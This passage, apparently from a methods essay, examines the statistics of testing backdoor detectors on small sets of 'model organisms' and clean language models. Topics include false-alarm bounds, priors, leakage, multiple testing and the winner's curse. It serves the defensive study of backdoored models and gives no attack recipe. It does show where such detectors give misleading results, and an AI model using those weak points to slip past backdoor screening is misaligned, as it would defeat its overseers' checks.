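The uncertainty about the detection rate has little effect on the predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. At a base rate of one in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, the predictive value is 0.36% at the low end of the detection rate's Wilson interval and 0.46% at the high end. For most flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.09%, and showing that would require testing about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. The study has more than three times as many organisms as clean models, even though anyone can download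 a clean model.

The scanner is more useful than this suggests. Each flag comes with a reconstructed trigger, so an analyst can try it and see whether the model does something sinister or just talks about biology. A pass is also informative, whatever the false-alarm rate. If the detection rate is 88%, a pass lowers the chance that a model hides a backdoor of the tested kind from 1 in 1,000 to between 1 in 6,500 and 1 in 8,200.

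### Bayesian estimates and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the false-alarm rate is below a value such as 0.21, whereas a 95% confidence bound of 0.21 doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. The analysis needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before the test. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has an average of a ÷ (a + b). If f of n clean models set off false alarms, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + f, b + n − f).

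Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After 0 false alarms on 13 clean models, the posterior is Beta(1, 14), and its upper 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or 0.19. This equals the exact bound for 0 false alarms on 14 clean models, so the prior has the same effect on the limit as one extra clean model without a false alarm.

The table gives the upper 95% limit for four priors:

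| Prior for the false-alarm rate | Before the test | After 0 of 3 | After 0 of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 53% | 19% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 99% | 44% | 13% |
| Average of 10%, Beta(1, 9) | 28% | 22% | 13% |
| Average of 1%, Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

With three clean models, the upper limit on the false alarm rate depends mostly on the prior. A prior that strongly favors low rates gives a limit of 2.9%, down from 3.0% before the test. Even the uniform and Jeffreys priors, both standard choices for an analyst with no particular opinion, give limits nine percentage points apart.

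The choice of prior affects the decision just as much. After zero false alarms on 13 clean models, the uniform prior gives the next clean model a 1 in 15 chance of a false alarm. If the detection rate also has a uniform prior and one in 1,000 models is bad, the next flagged model has about a 1.3% chance of being bad. Using the Beta(1, 99) prior for the false alarm rate instead raises that chance to 9%.

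Bullwinkel and colleagues give a reason to expect few false alarms. A candidate has to change the model's behaviour a great deal, which they think is unlikely unless something is wrong with the model. That may justify a lower prior than the uniform one, but a prior as strong as Beta(1, 99) is hard to justify when one clean model in 13 was close to the threshold.

### Small evaluations of language models

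Small samples cause the same problem in language model evaluations generally. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 that researchers with fewer than a few hundred data points should stop using the Wald interval and others based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. When questions came in related groups, only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

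The simulations favour the Bayesian intervals because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume, which guarantees correct average coverage. An appendix reports further simulations in which the true accuracies were mostly high or mostly low. In these, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the large-sample ones.

An interval with correct average coverage can still fail at the low rates that matter for false alarms. The standard Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. With a uniform prior and 0 false alarms out of 13, it runs from 0.2% to 23%. If the scanner's true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the interval would miss it every time, since any false alarms would only raise the lower limit. A one-sided interval, here from 0 to 19%, avoids this because it always starts at 0.

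Arawjo (2026) comes closest to a reply in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agreeing with *Position* about the large-sample intervals and recommending Wilson intervals for single proportions. Arawjo disagrees about how to compare two systems on the same items, as when two detectors scan the same organisms. For these comparisons, Arawjo found that a simple non-Bayesian interval, due to Bonett and Price, had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method in *Position* and ran much faster. Arawjo's software also doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give none for the 13 clean models. That default is sensible for methods that rely on approximations, but the exact bound of 0.21 is valid at any sample size.

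### Hierarchical models

Later work has mostly extended the Bayesian approach to data with several levels. *HiBayES*, a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical models to evaluation results and handles tasks that a model always or never solves. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own rate with a Beta prior, includes the uncertainty about these rates in the overall score, and uses that uncertainty to choose which prompt to sample next. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs of the same benchmark vary more than independent trials would, and added a parameter for the extra variation.

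For the scanner, a hierarchical model would give each base model its own detection rate and treat these rates as draws from a shared distribution. Estimates based on few organisms would then move towards the overall average. If the shared distribution averaged 88% and carried as much weight as ten organisms, the Qwen model's estimate would rise from 67% to 80%, and Phi-4-mini's would fall from 100% to 95%. In practice, the hierarchical model has to estimate this weight from only seven base models.

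The US standards agency NIST also recommends mixed models. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and gives wider intervals for the second. For the scanner, the corresponding population is backdoors in general. A hierarchical model could include a term for how much detection rates vary between triggers, but all 41 fixed-output organisms have the same trigger, so its estimate of that variation would come entirely from the prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) belongs to a tradition that uses a set of priors in such cases and reports the range of answers, which would be very wide with a single trigger.

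## Detectors fitted to the same few models

The exact bounds for perfect separation and for zero false alarms assume that the team fixed its detector before seeing the test models. Some detectors violate this assumption because researchers train them on the same labelled models they use for testing.

A detector can be trained without labelling any models as good or bad. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses one such probe as a baseline. The probe is built from 50 yes/no questions that mention no particular trigger, and its direction is the difference between the average activations for aligned and misaligned answers. *ArcGen* (2025) instead trains a detector on whole models, each labelled benign or backdoored. Each model is then a single training example, so the six-model team has only six examples.

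### Six models and 64 labellings

Suppose the six-model team trains a probe on its model labels. The team averages each model's activations at one layer, which gives 4,096 numbers per model, and looks for a weighted sum of these numbers that is high for the organisms and low for the clean models. Each model is then a point in 4,096 dimensions, and the probe is a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between the two groups of points.

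The team will always find such a boundary. It has only six labels to match, and it can adjust 4,096 weights and a cutoff to match them. The general result comes from Thomas Cover. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points under every possible labelling, provided that the points are in general position. Here that means that no point lies exactly on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. For N points, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is:

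2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that fits the earlier points can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. For six models, the formula gives:

| Features per model | Separable labellings out of 64 | Share |
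|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 19% |
| 2 | 32 | 50% |
| 3 | 52 | 81% |
| 4 | 62 | 97% |
| 5 or more | 64 | 100% |

The team could label its models at random and still get an AUC of 1 on the models it trained on. A correct permutation test involves refitting the probe for each of the 20 ways to choose three organisms. All 20 refits give an AUC of 1, so the p-value is 1, instead of the 0.05 the team would get without refitting.

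Training on single responses doesn't prevent separation, because 1,200 points are still fewer than the detector's 4,097 adjustable numbers. With random labels, the chance of separation falls to one half only at 8,194 points, twice that number. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) shows that separation persists in even larger samples if the labels depend on the features.

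Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also defined the classification of a new point as ambiguous if two boundaries both fit the training data but put the point on opposite sides. With 4,096 features, the classification of a seventh model is always ambiguous, because a flat boundary can also separate seven points under any labelling. Cover did not consider that points of the same class may lie close together, or that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both can help in practice, so the probe may work on a seventh model, but its score on the first six is no evidence that it does.

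### Logistic regression without a finite answer

Separation also causes trouble with a single feature. Suppose the team has a probe built from other data and wants to turn its scores into probabilities. It fits a logistic regression to the six averages:

probability of being an organism = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (score − c)))

Here c is the score at which the probability is 50%, and b is the slope. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. With c halfway between the two groups, at 0.555, the results are:

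| Slope b | Likelihood of the six labels | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 145 |
| 100 | 0.999997 | About 4,500 |

The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the slope increases but never reaches it, so the best slope is infinite. The standard error grows even faster than the slope. A Wald interval computed at a slope of 100 would run from about −8,600 to 8,800.

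In 1984 the statisticians Adelin Albert and John Anderson sorted datasets into three types:

- **Complete separation:** some boundary puts every case strictly on its correct side, as in this example.
- **Quasi-complete separation:** some boundary puts no case on the wrong side, but some cases lie exactly on it. This would happen if the highest clean model had scored 0.69, level with the lowest organism. The likelihood would then approach 1/4, and the slope would still be infinite.
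- **Overlap:** every boundary misclassifies something, as when the highest clean model scores 0.70. Only then are all the estimates finite.

When a logistic regression has no finite estimate, software stops at some large number and may report it as the answer. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* fits the same eight data points in several programs. SAS gives a slope of 4.5 with a standard error of 12.7, while R gives 15.3 with a standard error of 27,363 and a p-value of 1. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) includes a basketball example in which R gave no warning and showed no significant difference between a team that had lost all 17 of its games and one that had won 13 of 17.

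Any positive slope leaves the models in the same order, so the slope affects the predicted probabilities but not the AUC. With a steep enough slope, a new model scoring 0.56 gets a probability near 1 of being an organism and one scoring 0.55 gets a probability near 0, although the team has never seen a model score between 0.42 and 0.69.

### Firth's penalty and weakly informative priors

In 1993 David Firth proposed adding a term to the log-likelihood to reduce the bias of its estimates:

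penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ log |XᵀWX|

X has one row per model, containing a 1 and the model's score. W is a diagonal matrix with p(1 − p) for each model, where p is its fitted probability. The determinant |XᵀWX| measures how much information the data give about the coefficients. As the slope grows, every p approaches 0 or 1, so the determinant shrinks to zero and its logarithm falls without limit. The log-likelihood can't rise above zero, so the penalty eventually outweighs any gain in log-likelihood and the best slope is finite. Heinze and Schemper (2002, *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression*) showed that this penalty solves the problem of infinite estimates.

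For the six models, the penalised slope is about 10, so each 0.1 increase in the score multiplies the odds that a model is an organism by about 2.7. The fitted probabilities are 93% for the highest-scoring organism, 79% for the lowest-scoring organism, 21% for the highest-scoring clean model and 8% for the lowest-scoring clean model.

The slope remains very uncertain, with a Wald interval from about −3 to 23. Heinze and Schemper often prefer a profile interval, which contains every slope whose penalised likelihood isn't too far below the maximum. Here it runs from about 0.9 to 28, so an extra 0.1 could multiply the odds by anything from 1.1 to 16. The corresponding test of a zero slope has a p-value of about 0.03, whereas the exact two-sided permutation test gives 0.10, so the profile method understates the uncertainty with six models.

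Kosmidis and Firth proved that the penalised estimates are always finite and that the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. They also point out that a given set of scores allows only finitely many sets of labels, and so only finitely many intervals. If the true slope is steeper than every value in those intervals, none of them contains it. Their proof requires at least as many cases as coefficients, so it doesn't cover a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to six models.

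A Bayesian prior on the coefficients has a similar effect. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) recommends rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 0.5 and giving its coefficient a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5. In the simplest case, this is much like adding half a success and half a failure to the data. The prior subtracts log(1 + (β/2.5)²) from the log-likelihood, where β is the rescaled slope. For the six models, the most probable slope is then about 9.5 on the original scale, close to Firth's answer, but doubling the prior's scale raises that slope to 13. The six scores are evidence against a shallow slope but not against a very steep one, so the upper end of the plausible range depends on the prior.

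Priors and similar penalties also work when there are more features than models. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is a common choice for probes. Many boundaries fit the labels, and the penalty determines which one ridge regression picks.

In *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies*, Park, Lipka and Eck (2021) put a one-sided interval around each fitted probability rather than changing the likelihood. These intervals are widest next to the gap between the two groups' scores. For the clean model that scored 0.42, the 95% interval for the probability of being a model organism would run from 0 to 0.95.

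### Keeping whole models out of the fit

To learn how a fitted detector performs on new models, the team has to test it on models it wasn't fitted to. Cross-validation does this repeatedly, each time leaving out a different part of the data, fitting the detector to the rest, and testing it on the part left out.

The test score can depend heavily on how the team splits the data. If the team splits its 1,200 responses at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, each of the six models has about 160 responses in the training set and 40 in the test set. The probe can learn to recognise each model by some quirk and associate that quirk with the model's label. It would then do very well on the test responses without having learned anything about the bad property. This is called leakage, because information about the test cases has reached the training set.

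The team can check for leakage by shuffling the labels between models and repeating the whole procedure. If the AUC stays high under false labels, the probe is recognising models. Holding out prompts doesn't prevent this, since the same six models answer the held-out prompts. The team needs to hold out all of a model's responses together.

Leaving out one organism at a time may still be too little. Suppose someone trained a detector on the thirteen organisms that Cooney and colleagues built from seven behaviours and two base models. Twelve of them have a twin with the same behaviour on the other base model, so leaving out only one of the pair would keep the other in the training set. A claim about new behaviours requires leaving out both twins, and a claim about new recipes requires leaving out every seed of a recipe. Medical researchers do something similar when they combine studies. For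 example, *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* leaves out one whole study or patient registry at a time. A claim about new base models requires leaving out every organism built on one base model. *ArcGen* tests on unseen architectures because different architectures produce different outputs even when trained on the same data.

Setting a threshold is also a form of fitting. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score among clean models kept out of the detector's other calibration steps. Two of six other clean models exceeded it, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a rescaling step, none of the six did. But these same models had exposed the problem that the rescaling fixed, so this result is weaker evidence than zero false alarms on six new models would be. Even that would be consistent with a false-alarm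 rate of up to 39%.

For one base model, Qwen, the threshold was set using a single clean model. If the next clean model is of the same kind, it has a 50% chance of scoring higher than the first. The chance that a new clean model scores above the highest of k similar ones is 1/(k + 1), so keeping the expected false-alarm rate to 5% with this kind of threshold takes at least 19 clean models.

### The leave-one-out trap

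With six models, leave-one-out testing can give a badly misleading AUC. This method scores each model with a probe trained on the other five, then computes the AUC from the six scores.

Consider a detector that learns nothing except how common organisms are in its training set, and gives that share as its score for every model:

- When the team leaves out an organism, two of the remaining five models are organisms, so the organism scores 2/5.
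- When it leaves out a clean model, three of the remaining five are organisms, so the clean model scores 3/5.

Every clean model scores above every organism, so the AUC is 0. An uninformative detector should get 0.5. If the team assumed the sign was backwards and flipped the scores, it would report an AUC of 1.00.

Real detectors can have the same problem, because regularisation pulls their predictions towards the training average. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports simulations with random features and random labels, where the correct AUC is 0.5. Regularised logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, and with strong regularisation the AUC was 0. The other methods tested, random forests and nearest neighbours, averaged 0.48. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias* (Geroldinger, Lusa and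 colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a sample of 20 cases, five of them positive, with a feature unrelated to the labels. The AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression.

A team would be suspicious of an AUC of 0, but a milder bias is easier to miss because it only makes a useful detector look mediocre. The bias also distorts tuning. Because it is smaller with weaker regularisation, a team that picks the setting with the best leave-one-out AUC will tend to regularise too little.

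The bias doesn't always appear. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, found it in ridge regression with 10 features but not with 1,000, at the same penalty setting. A probe with 4,096 features may therefore not show it, unless its regularisation is strong.

As a simple fix, Austin and colleagues propose dropping a random clean model from the training set whenever an organism is left out, and a random organism whenever a clean model is left out. Every probe then trains on two organisms and two clean models, so each class always makes up half the training set. Across 49 public datasets cut down to 50 cases each, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. They advise against standardising each score against the training predictions instead, because that inflated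 the AUC for some methods.

### Leave-pair-out cross-validation

Another remedy is to leave out one organism and one clean model together:

1. Train the detector on the other two organisms and two clean models.
2. Score the two models left out. Count 1 if the organism scores higher and ½ for a tie.
3. Repeat for all nine pairs and average the results.

The detector that uses only class frequencies now gives both models a score of 1/2 every time, so its AUC is 0.5. The method works because it compares only scores from the same fit.

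Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, tested leave-one-out and leave-pair-out cross-validation on records from Down syndrome screening. They split the data into 50 small sets, each with 15 or 16 cases and about four times as many controls, and compared each estimate with the fitted model's AUC on all the other sets. Leave-one-out estimates were systematically too low, while leave-pair-out estimates showed no significant bias. Montoya Perez and colleagues also found almost no bias for leave-pair-out in simulations with 30 cases and no real signal. Some of their simulations had as few as three positive cases, and the estimates in those varied much more from sample to sample.

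The low bias applies to detectors trained on slightly less data than the final one. With six models, each detector trains on four, a third fewer than the detector the team plans to use, so the estimate may be too low. The method also doesn't produce a single ranking of the models, which the team would need to draw an ROC curve. Montoya Perez and colleagues get one by comparing every pair of models, including pairs from the same class, and ranking the models by their number of wins.

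A confidence interval is harder to get. Even three pairs with no model in common aren't independent tests, because the models in each pair are also used to train the detectors that score the other two pairs. The lower bound of 0.37 for three correct pairs is therefore no longer guaranteed to hold at its stated confidence level. Montoya Perez and colleagues leave proper intervals for future work.

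A permutation test remains valid if the team repeats the entire leave-pair-out procedure for all 20 ways to label three of the six models as organisms. That takes 180 fits, which is quick for a linear probe. But for most linear methods, swapping the two labels on every model reverses the sign of every score, so the AUC stays the same. Each AUC therefore occurs at least twice among the 20 labelings, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four organisms and four clean models, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

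If the team can build more models, it can fit the detector to some, freeze it, and test it on the rest. With six organisms and six clean models split evenly, perfect separation in the test half again supports the exact bound of 0.37. But splitting makes the estimate noisier. Smith, Seaman and colleagues found that it produced larger errors than leave-pair-out. A probe built from questions instead of model labels needs no split, so all twelve models can be used to test it.

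## Choosing the best of many detectors

Holding whole models out of the fit keeps their labels from influencing the probe's weights, but a team usually makes other choices while knowing those labels. In the six-model example, the draft reports only the one layer of 32 that perfectly separated the organisms from the clean models. Even if the weights came from other data, the team could pick that layer only because it knew which three models were the organisms.

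### How the choices multiply

Besides the layer, a team can usually vary:

- the token position where the probe reads the activations, such as the last token of the prompt or an average over the response
- the type of probe
- the wording of the prompts, or of the question a transcript judge has to answer
- the direction of the score, meaning whether high or low values count as suspicious
- the threshold
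- which organisms to include

With 32 layers, two token positions, two types of probe, three wordings and both directions, the team already has 32 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 768 detectors. Even if all of them are worthless, each has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three organisms above all three clean models, so on average about 38 would have an AUC of 1.00.

Reversing a score's direction turns an AUC of 0.27 into 0.73. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. One detector had an AUC of 0.27 on a set of factual questions. The results table lists the 0.27, and the reversed value appears only in a note. If the six-model team accepts either direction, a worthless score has a 10% chance of perfect separation instead of 5%.

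Leaving out an organism can have a similar effect. Suppose the team built four organisms and is willing to drop one as a failed attempt. A worthless detector then has a 4/35, or 11%, chance of ranking at least three of the four above all three clean models. Dropping an organism is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the detector's scores. For example, Cooney and colleagues left out their fourteenth organism because it didn't lie consistently.

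The threshold doesn't change the AUC, but if the team sets it after seeing the scores, every perfect ranking also becomes 100% accuracy.

Suppose the team looked at layer 16 first, liked the result and stopped. If it would have tried other layers after a bad result, its chance of ending up with a perfect score was still higher than 5%, even though it tested only one layer.

### Thirty-two chances at a perfect score

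If the 32 layers gave independent scores and none had anything to do with the bad property, the chance that at least one would separate the six models perfectly is:

1 − (19/20)³² = 0.81

If the team accepts either direction at each layer, it is 97%. More models make such accidents rarer:

| Independent worthless detectors | 3 v 3 | 4 v 4 | 5 v 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
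| 10 | 40% | 13% | 4% |
| 32 | 81% | 37% | 12% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |

Each layer in a real network adds to the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers often rank the models in much the same way. If all 32 layers always gave the same ranking, the chance of at least one perfect score would be only 5%. If they formed four blocks of eight, with identical rankings within a block and independent rankings between blocks, it would be 19%. The figure for a real network is probably somewhere between 5% and the 81% for fully independent layers, and the team can't tell where without looking at its own scores.

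Correlation between layers doesn't change the average number of worthless layers that get a perfect score, which is 32/20 = 1.6. It makes them cluster, so most studies have none and a few have many. If eight neighbouring layers all separate the models, they may therefore reflect a single coincidence rather than eight independent pieces of evidence.

### Correcting the p-values

Statisticians have several procedures for testing many hypotheses at once. Suppose a team tests four detectors on five organisms and five clean models, with these results:

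| Detector | AUC | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.016 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.028 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| D | 0.76 | 0.111 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 for each of the four detectors. Only A passes. The chance that at least one worthless detector passes is at most 5%, however the detectors are correlated.

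Holm's procedure, from 1979, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4. If it passes, the procedure compares the next smallest with 0.05/3, then the next with 0.05/2, and so on until one fails. Here A and B pass, and C fails. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of worthless detectors among those that pass. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/4. That detector and every detector before it in the list pass, so A, B and C all pass. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with some kinds of positive correlation. The procedure suits a team that is screening many detectors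 for further work and can tolerate a few worthless ones better than it suits a team that will rely on a single winner.

None of these three procedures measures how similar the detectors are. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's permutation method does so by using the highest score in the whole search as its test statistic. For the six-model team, it works like this:

1. Compute the AUC at all 32 layers and record the highest.
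2. Relabel three of the six models as organisms, leave all the scores as they are, and again record the highest AUC across the 32 layers.
3. Do this for all 20 possible labellings, including the true one.
4. The p-value is the share of labellings whose highest AUC is at least as high as the one from the true labels.

If no scores are tied, the team can work out the p-value by hand. Each layer separates the models perfectly under exactly one labelling, the one that calls its three highest-scoring models organisms. So if the true labels give a perfect score at any layer, the p-value is the number of different sets of top three models across the 32 layers, divided by 20. It is 0.05 if the organisms are the top three at every layer, and 0.35 if there are seven different sets. With 32 independent, uninformative layers, there would be about 16 different sets on average, for a p-value of about 0.8.

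If the team also searched over wordings or types of probe, it has to repeat that whole search, and any fitting that used the labels, for every labelling.

### How many tests a few models can support

The lowest p-value that a ranking can give depends on the number of models, and this limits how many tests a perfect result can survive:

| Models in each group | Lowest p-value | Most tests a perfect score survives (Bonferroni) |
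|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 12 |
| 6 | 1/924 | 46 |
| 8 | 1/12,870 | 643 |
| 10 | 1/184,756 | 9,237 |

With three organisms and three clean models, no result can remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests. A search over 32 layers needs at least six models in each group, and the search over 768 detectors needs at least nine. Holm's procedure needs just as many for the best detector, because it tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni threshold.

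The other two procedures have an exception, but it rarely applies. With three models in each group, the result passes Benjamini-Hochberg only if all 32 layers separate the models perfectly. The permutation method applied to the AUC has the same requirement, because the p-value rises to 0.10 if even one layer ranks a different three models highest.

The team could instead use a statistic that depends on the size of the gap, such as the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within groups. Layers that separate the groups perfectly would then no longer tie, and a p-value of 0.05 would be possible with any number of layers. But to reach 0.05, the true labels would have to give the largest value of all 20 labellings. With three models per group, some layer can easily have a very small spread by luck, and so a large value, under one of the other 19 labellings. The team would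 also have to choose the statistic before seeing the scores.

Adding clean models helps when many detectors are tested. With three organisms and 14 clean models, there are 680 possible labellings, so a perfect score remains significant after Bonferroni correction for up to 34 tests. However, the lower bound on the AUC is still 0.37.

### The winner's curse

A corrected p-value can show that the best detector is probably better than chance, but it does not correct that detector's measured AUC, which is still too high. Suppose each of the 32 layers has a true AUC of 0.70, with exponential scores. Each layer then has a 19% chance of perfectly separating three organisms from three clean models. If the layers are independent, at least one almost certainly will, and the team will report an AUC of 1.00 for a detector whose true AUC is 0.70.

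Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The bias is smaller in larger studies but doesn't disappear. With 50 models in each group and a true AUC of 0.80 at every layer, the highest measured AUC among 32 independent layers would average roughly 0.89.

*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (Boulesteix and Strobl, 2009) measured the effect on real data. Boulesteix and Strobl applied 124 variants of ten standard classification methods to gene measurements from 62 colon tissue samples and 102 prostate samples. They shuffled the labels 20 times, so that no method could learn anything real, and recorded the lowest cross-validated error each time. The median was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data, while always guessing the more common class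 would be wrong 35% and 49% of the time. Most of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and tuning each method added only moderately to it.

They also repeated the search on random subsets of the real data, using 60% to 95% of each sample. The lowest error stayed at about 12% to 13% for colon and 5% to 6% for prostate at every size. Each method tends to do worse with less data, but its estimated error also becomes noisier, so the lowest of the 124 estimates can fall further below the true error by chance. The best result from a small study can therefore look as good as the best result from a large one.

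Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting the lowest error on the real labels next to the lowest error on shuffled labels, for example 11% against 31% for the colon data. This resembles the permutation method and adjusts for the number of methods tried, but it doesn't give the error rate to expect from the best method.

A team can correct a lower bound for picking the best of the 32 layers by dividing the bound's 5% error rate by 32. With three separate pairs, this lowers the bound from 0.05^(1/3) = 0.37 to (0.05/32)^(1/3) = 0.12, and with ten pairs, from 0.74 to 0.52. The corrected bounds hold for whichever layer the team picks, but they are low because they allow for the worst case at every layer.

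### Nested validation and locked detectors

Nested validation repeats the choice of detector within each round of testing. The six-model team could do this in leave-pair-out cross-validation by using the four remaining models in each of the nine rounds to choose the layer as well as to fit the probe.

The two models left out in each round don't affect which layer is chosen, so a worthless search scores about 0.5 on average. But the search may pick a different layer in each of the nine rounds, so the result estimates how well the whole search works, not how well the layer in the draft works.

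The choice of layer is also nearly arbitrary with so few models. A layer with no real signal separates two organisms from two clean models one time in six, so about five of the 32 layers would do so by luck, and the team would need some rule for choosing among them. This does little harm if many layers carry a strong signal, but if only one or two do, the search will often miss them.

Boulesteix and Strobl accept nested validation for tuning a single method but hesitate to recommend it for choosing between methods, because the result is hard to interpret and the procedure takes a lot of computation. They prefer an untouched validation set, which they consider practical with about 150 cases or more.

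For model organisms, the equivalent is to lock the detector and test it on held-out organisms, which played no part in fitting, tuning or choosing it. Locking means fixing the layer, token position, wording, weights, direction and threshold, ideally in a public plan. If the six-model team locked its layer and tested it on three new organisms and three new clean models, a perfect score would again give a valid p-value of 0.05 and a valid lower bound of 0.37, however large the original search was.

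A set of new organisms can provide only one such test. If the result disappoints and the team switches to another layer, those organisms have influenced the choice of detector, so the next test needs different ones.

### What happened in cancer genomics

Cancer researchers ran into these problems about 25 years ago, when microarrays let them measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tumours. Some teams reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost without error.

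Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, traced such results to choosing the genes before cross-validating the classifier. Earlier researchers had used all the samples to choose the genes, so each left-out sample had already helped to choose the genes that would classify it. With three genes chosen this way from the 2,000 in the colon data, the leave-one-out error was 6.5%. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection within each round of cross-validation, the error was about 15%. For a leukaemia dataset, the same change raised the error from zero to about 5%.

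They then shuffled the colon labels 20 times. With 128 selected genes, the flawed procedure still gave an average error close to zero. The corrected one gave between 40% and 45%, as it should when the labels are random. Simon (2006) wrote that each round must develop the model from scratch, without any information from the samples left out. He also said that biomedical scientists, statisticians and computer scientists often overlook this.

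A single split into training and test samples can also mislead, because another split might give a different answer. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalysed seven published studies with many random splits. According to a summary in *Funktionelle Genomik und Tumorprognose* (Bischoff, 2005), classification was very unreliable in five of the studies, and the published results of all seven were too optimistic.

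A gene signature (a set of genes whose activity researchers combine into one score) can also pass every test against chance and still be no better than a random set of genes. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested three signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer, taken from studies of laughter after a meal, social defeat in mice and the location of skin cells. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients.

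Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the published signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors. This was mainly because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and 58% of the measured genes were correlated with a marker of how fast cells divide. Adjusting for this marker removed most of the association for both published and random signatures.

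In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, researchers with their own signature reply to Venet and colleagues. They point out that Venet and colleagues counted associations in both directions, although a biological signature predicts only one, and that fixing the direction halves the number of chance results. They also argue that a random signature that works in one group of patients will fail in others.

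*A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* gives the second argument some support. It tested more than five million random signatures, and only 1,138 were significant in each of three patient groups. None of these held up in a fourth group after correction for multiple tests. But testing on new patients only removes signatures that succeeded by chance. Venet and colleagues repeated their analysis in a second group of breast cancer patients and again found that most published signatures did not beat the best 5% of random ones, because cell division mattered in that group too. A detector that responds to fine-tuning in general could likewise succeed on one set of model organisms after another.

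### A perfect score for sepsis

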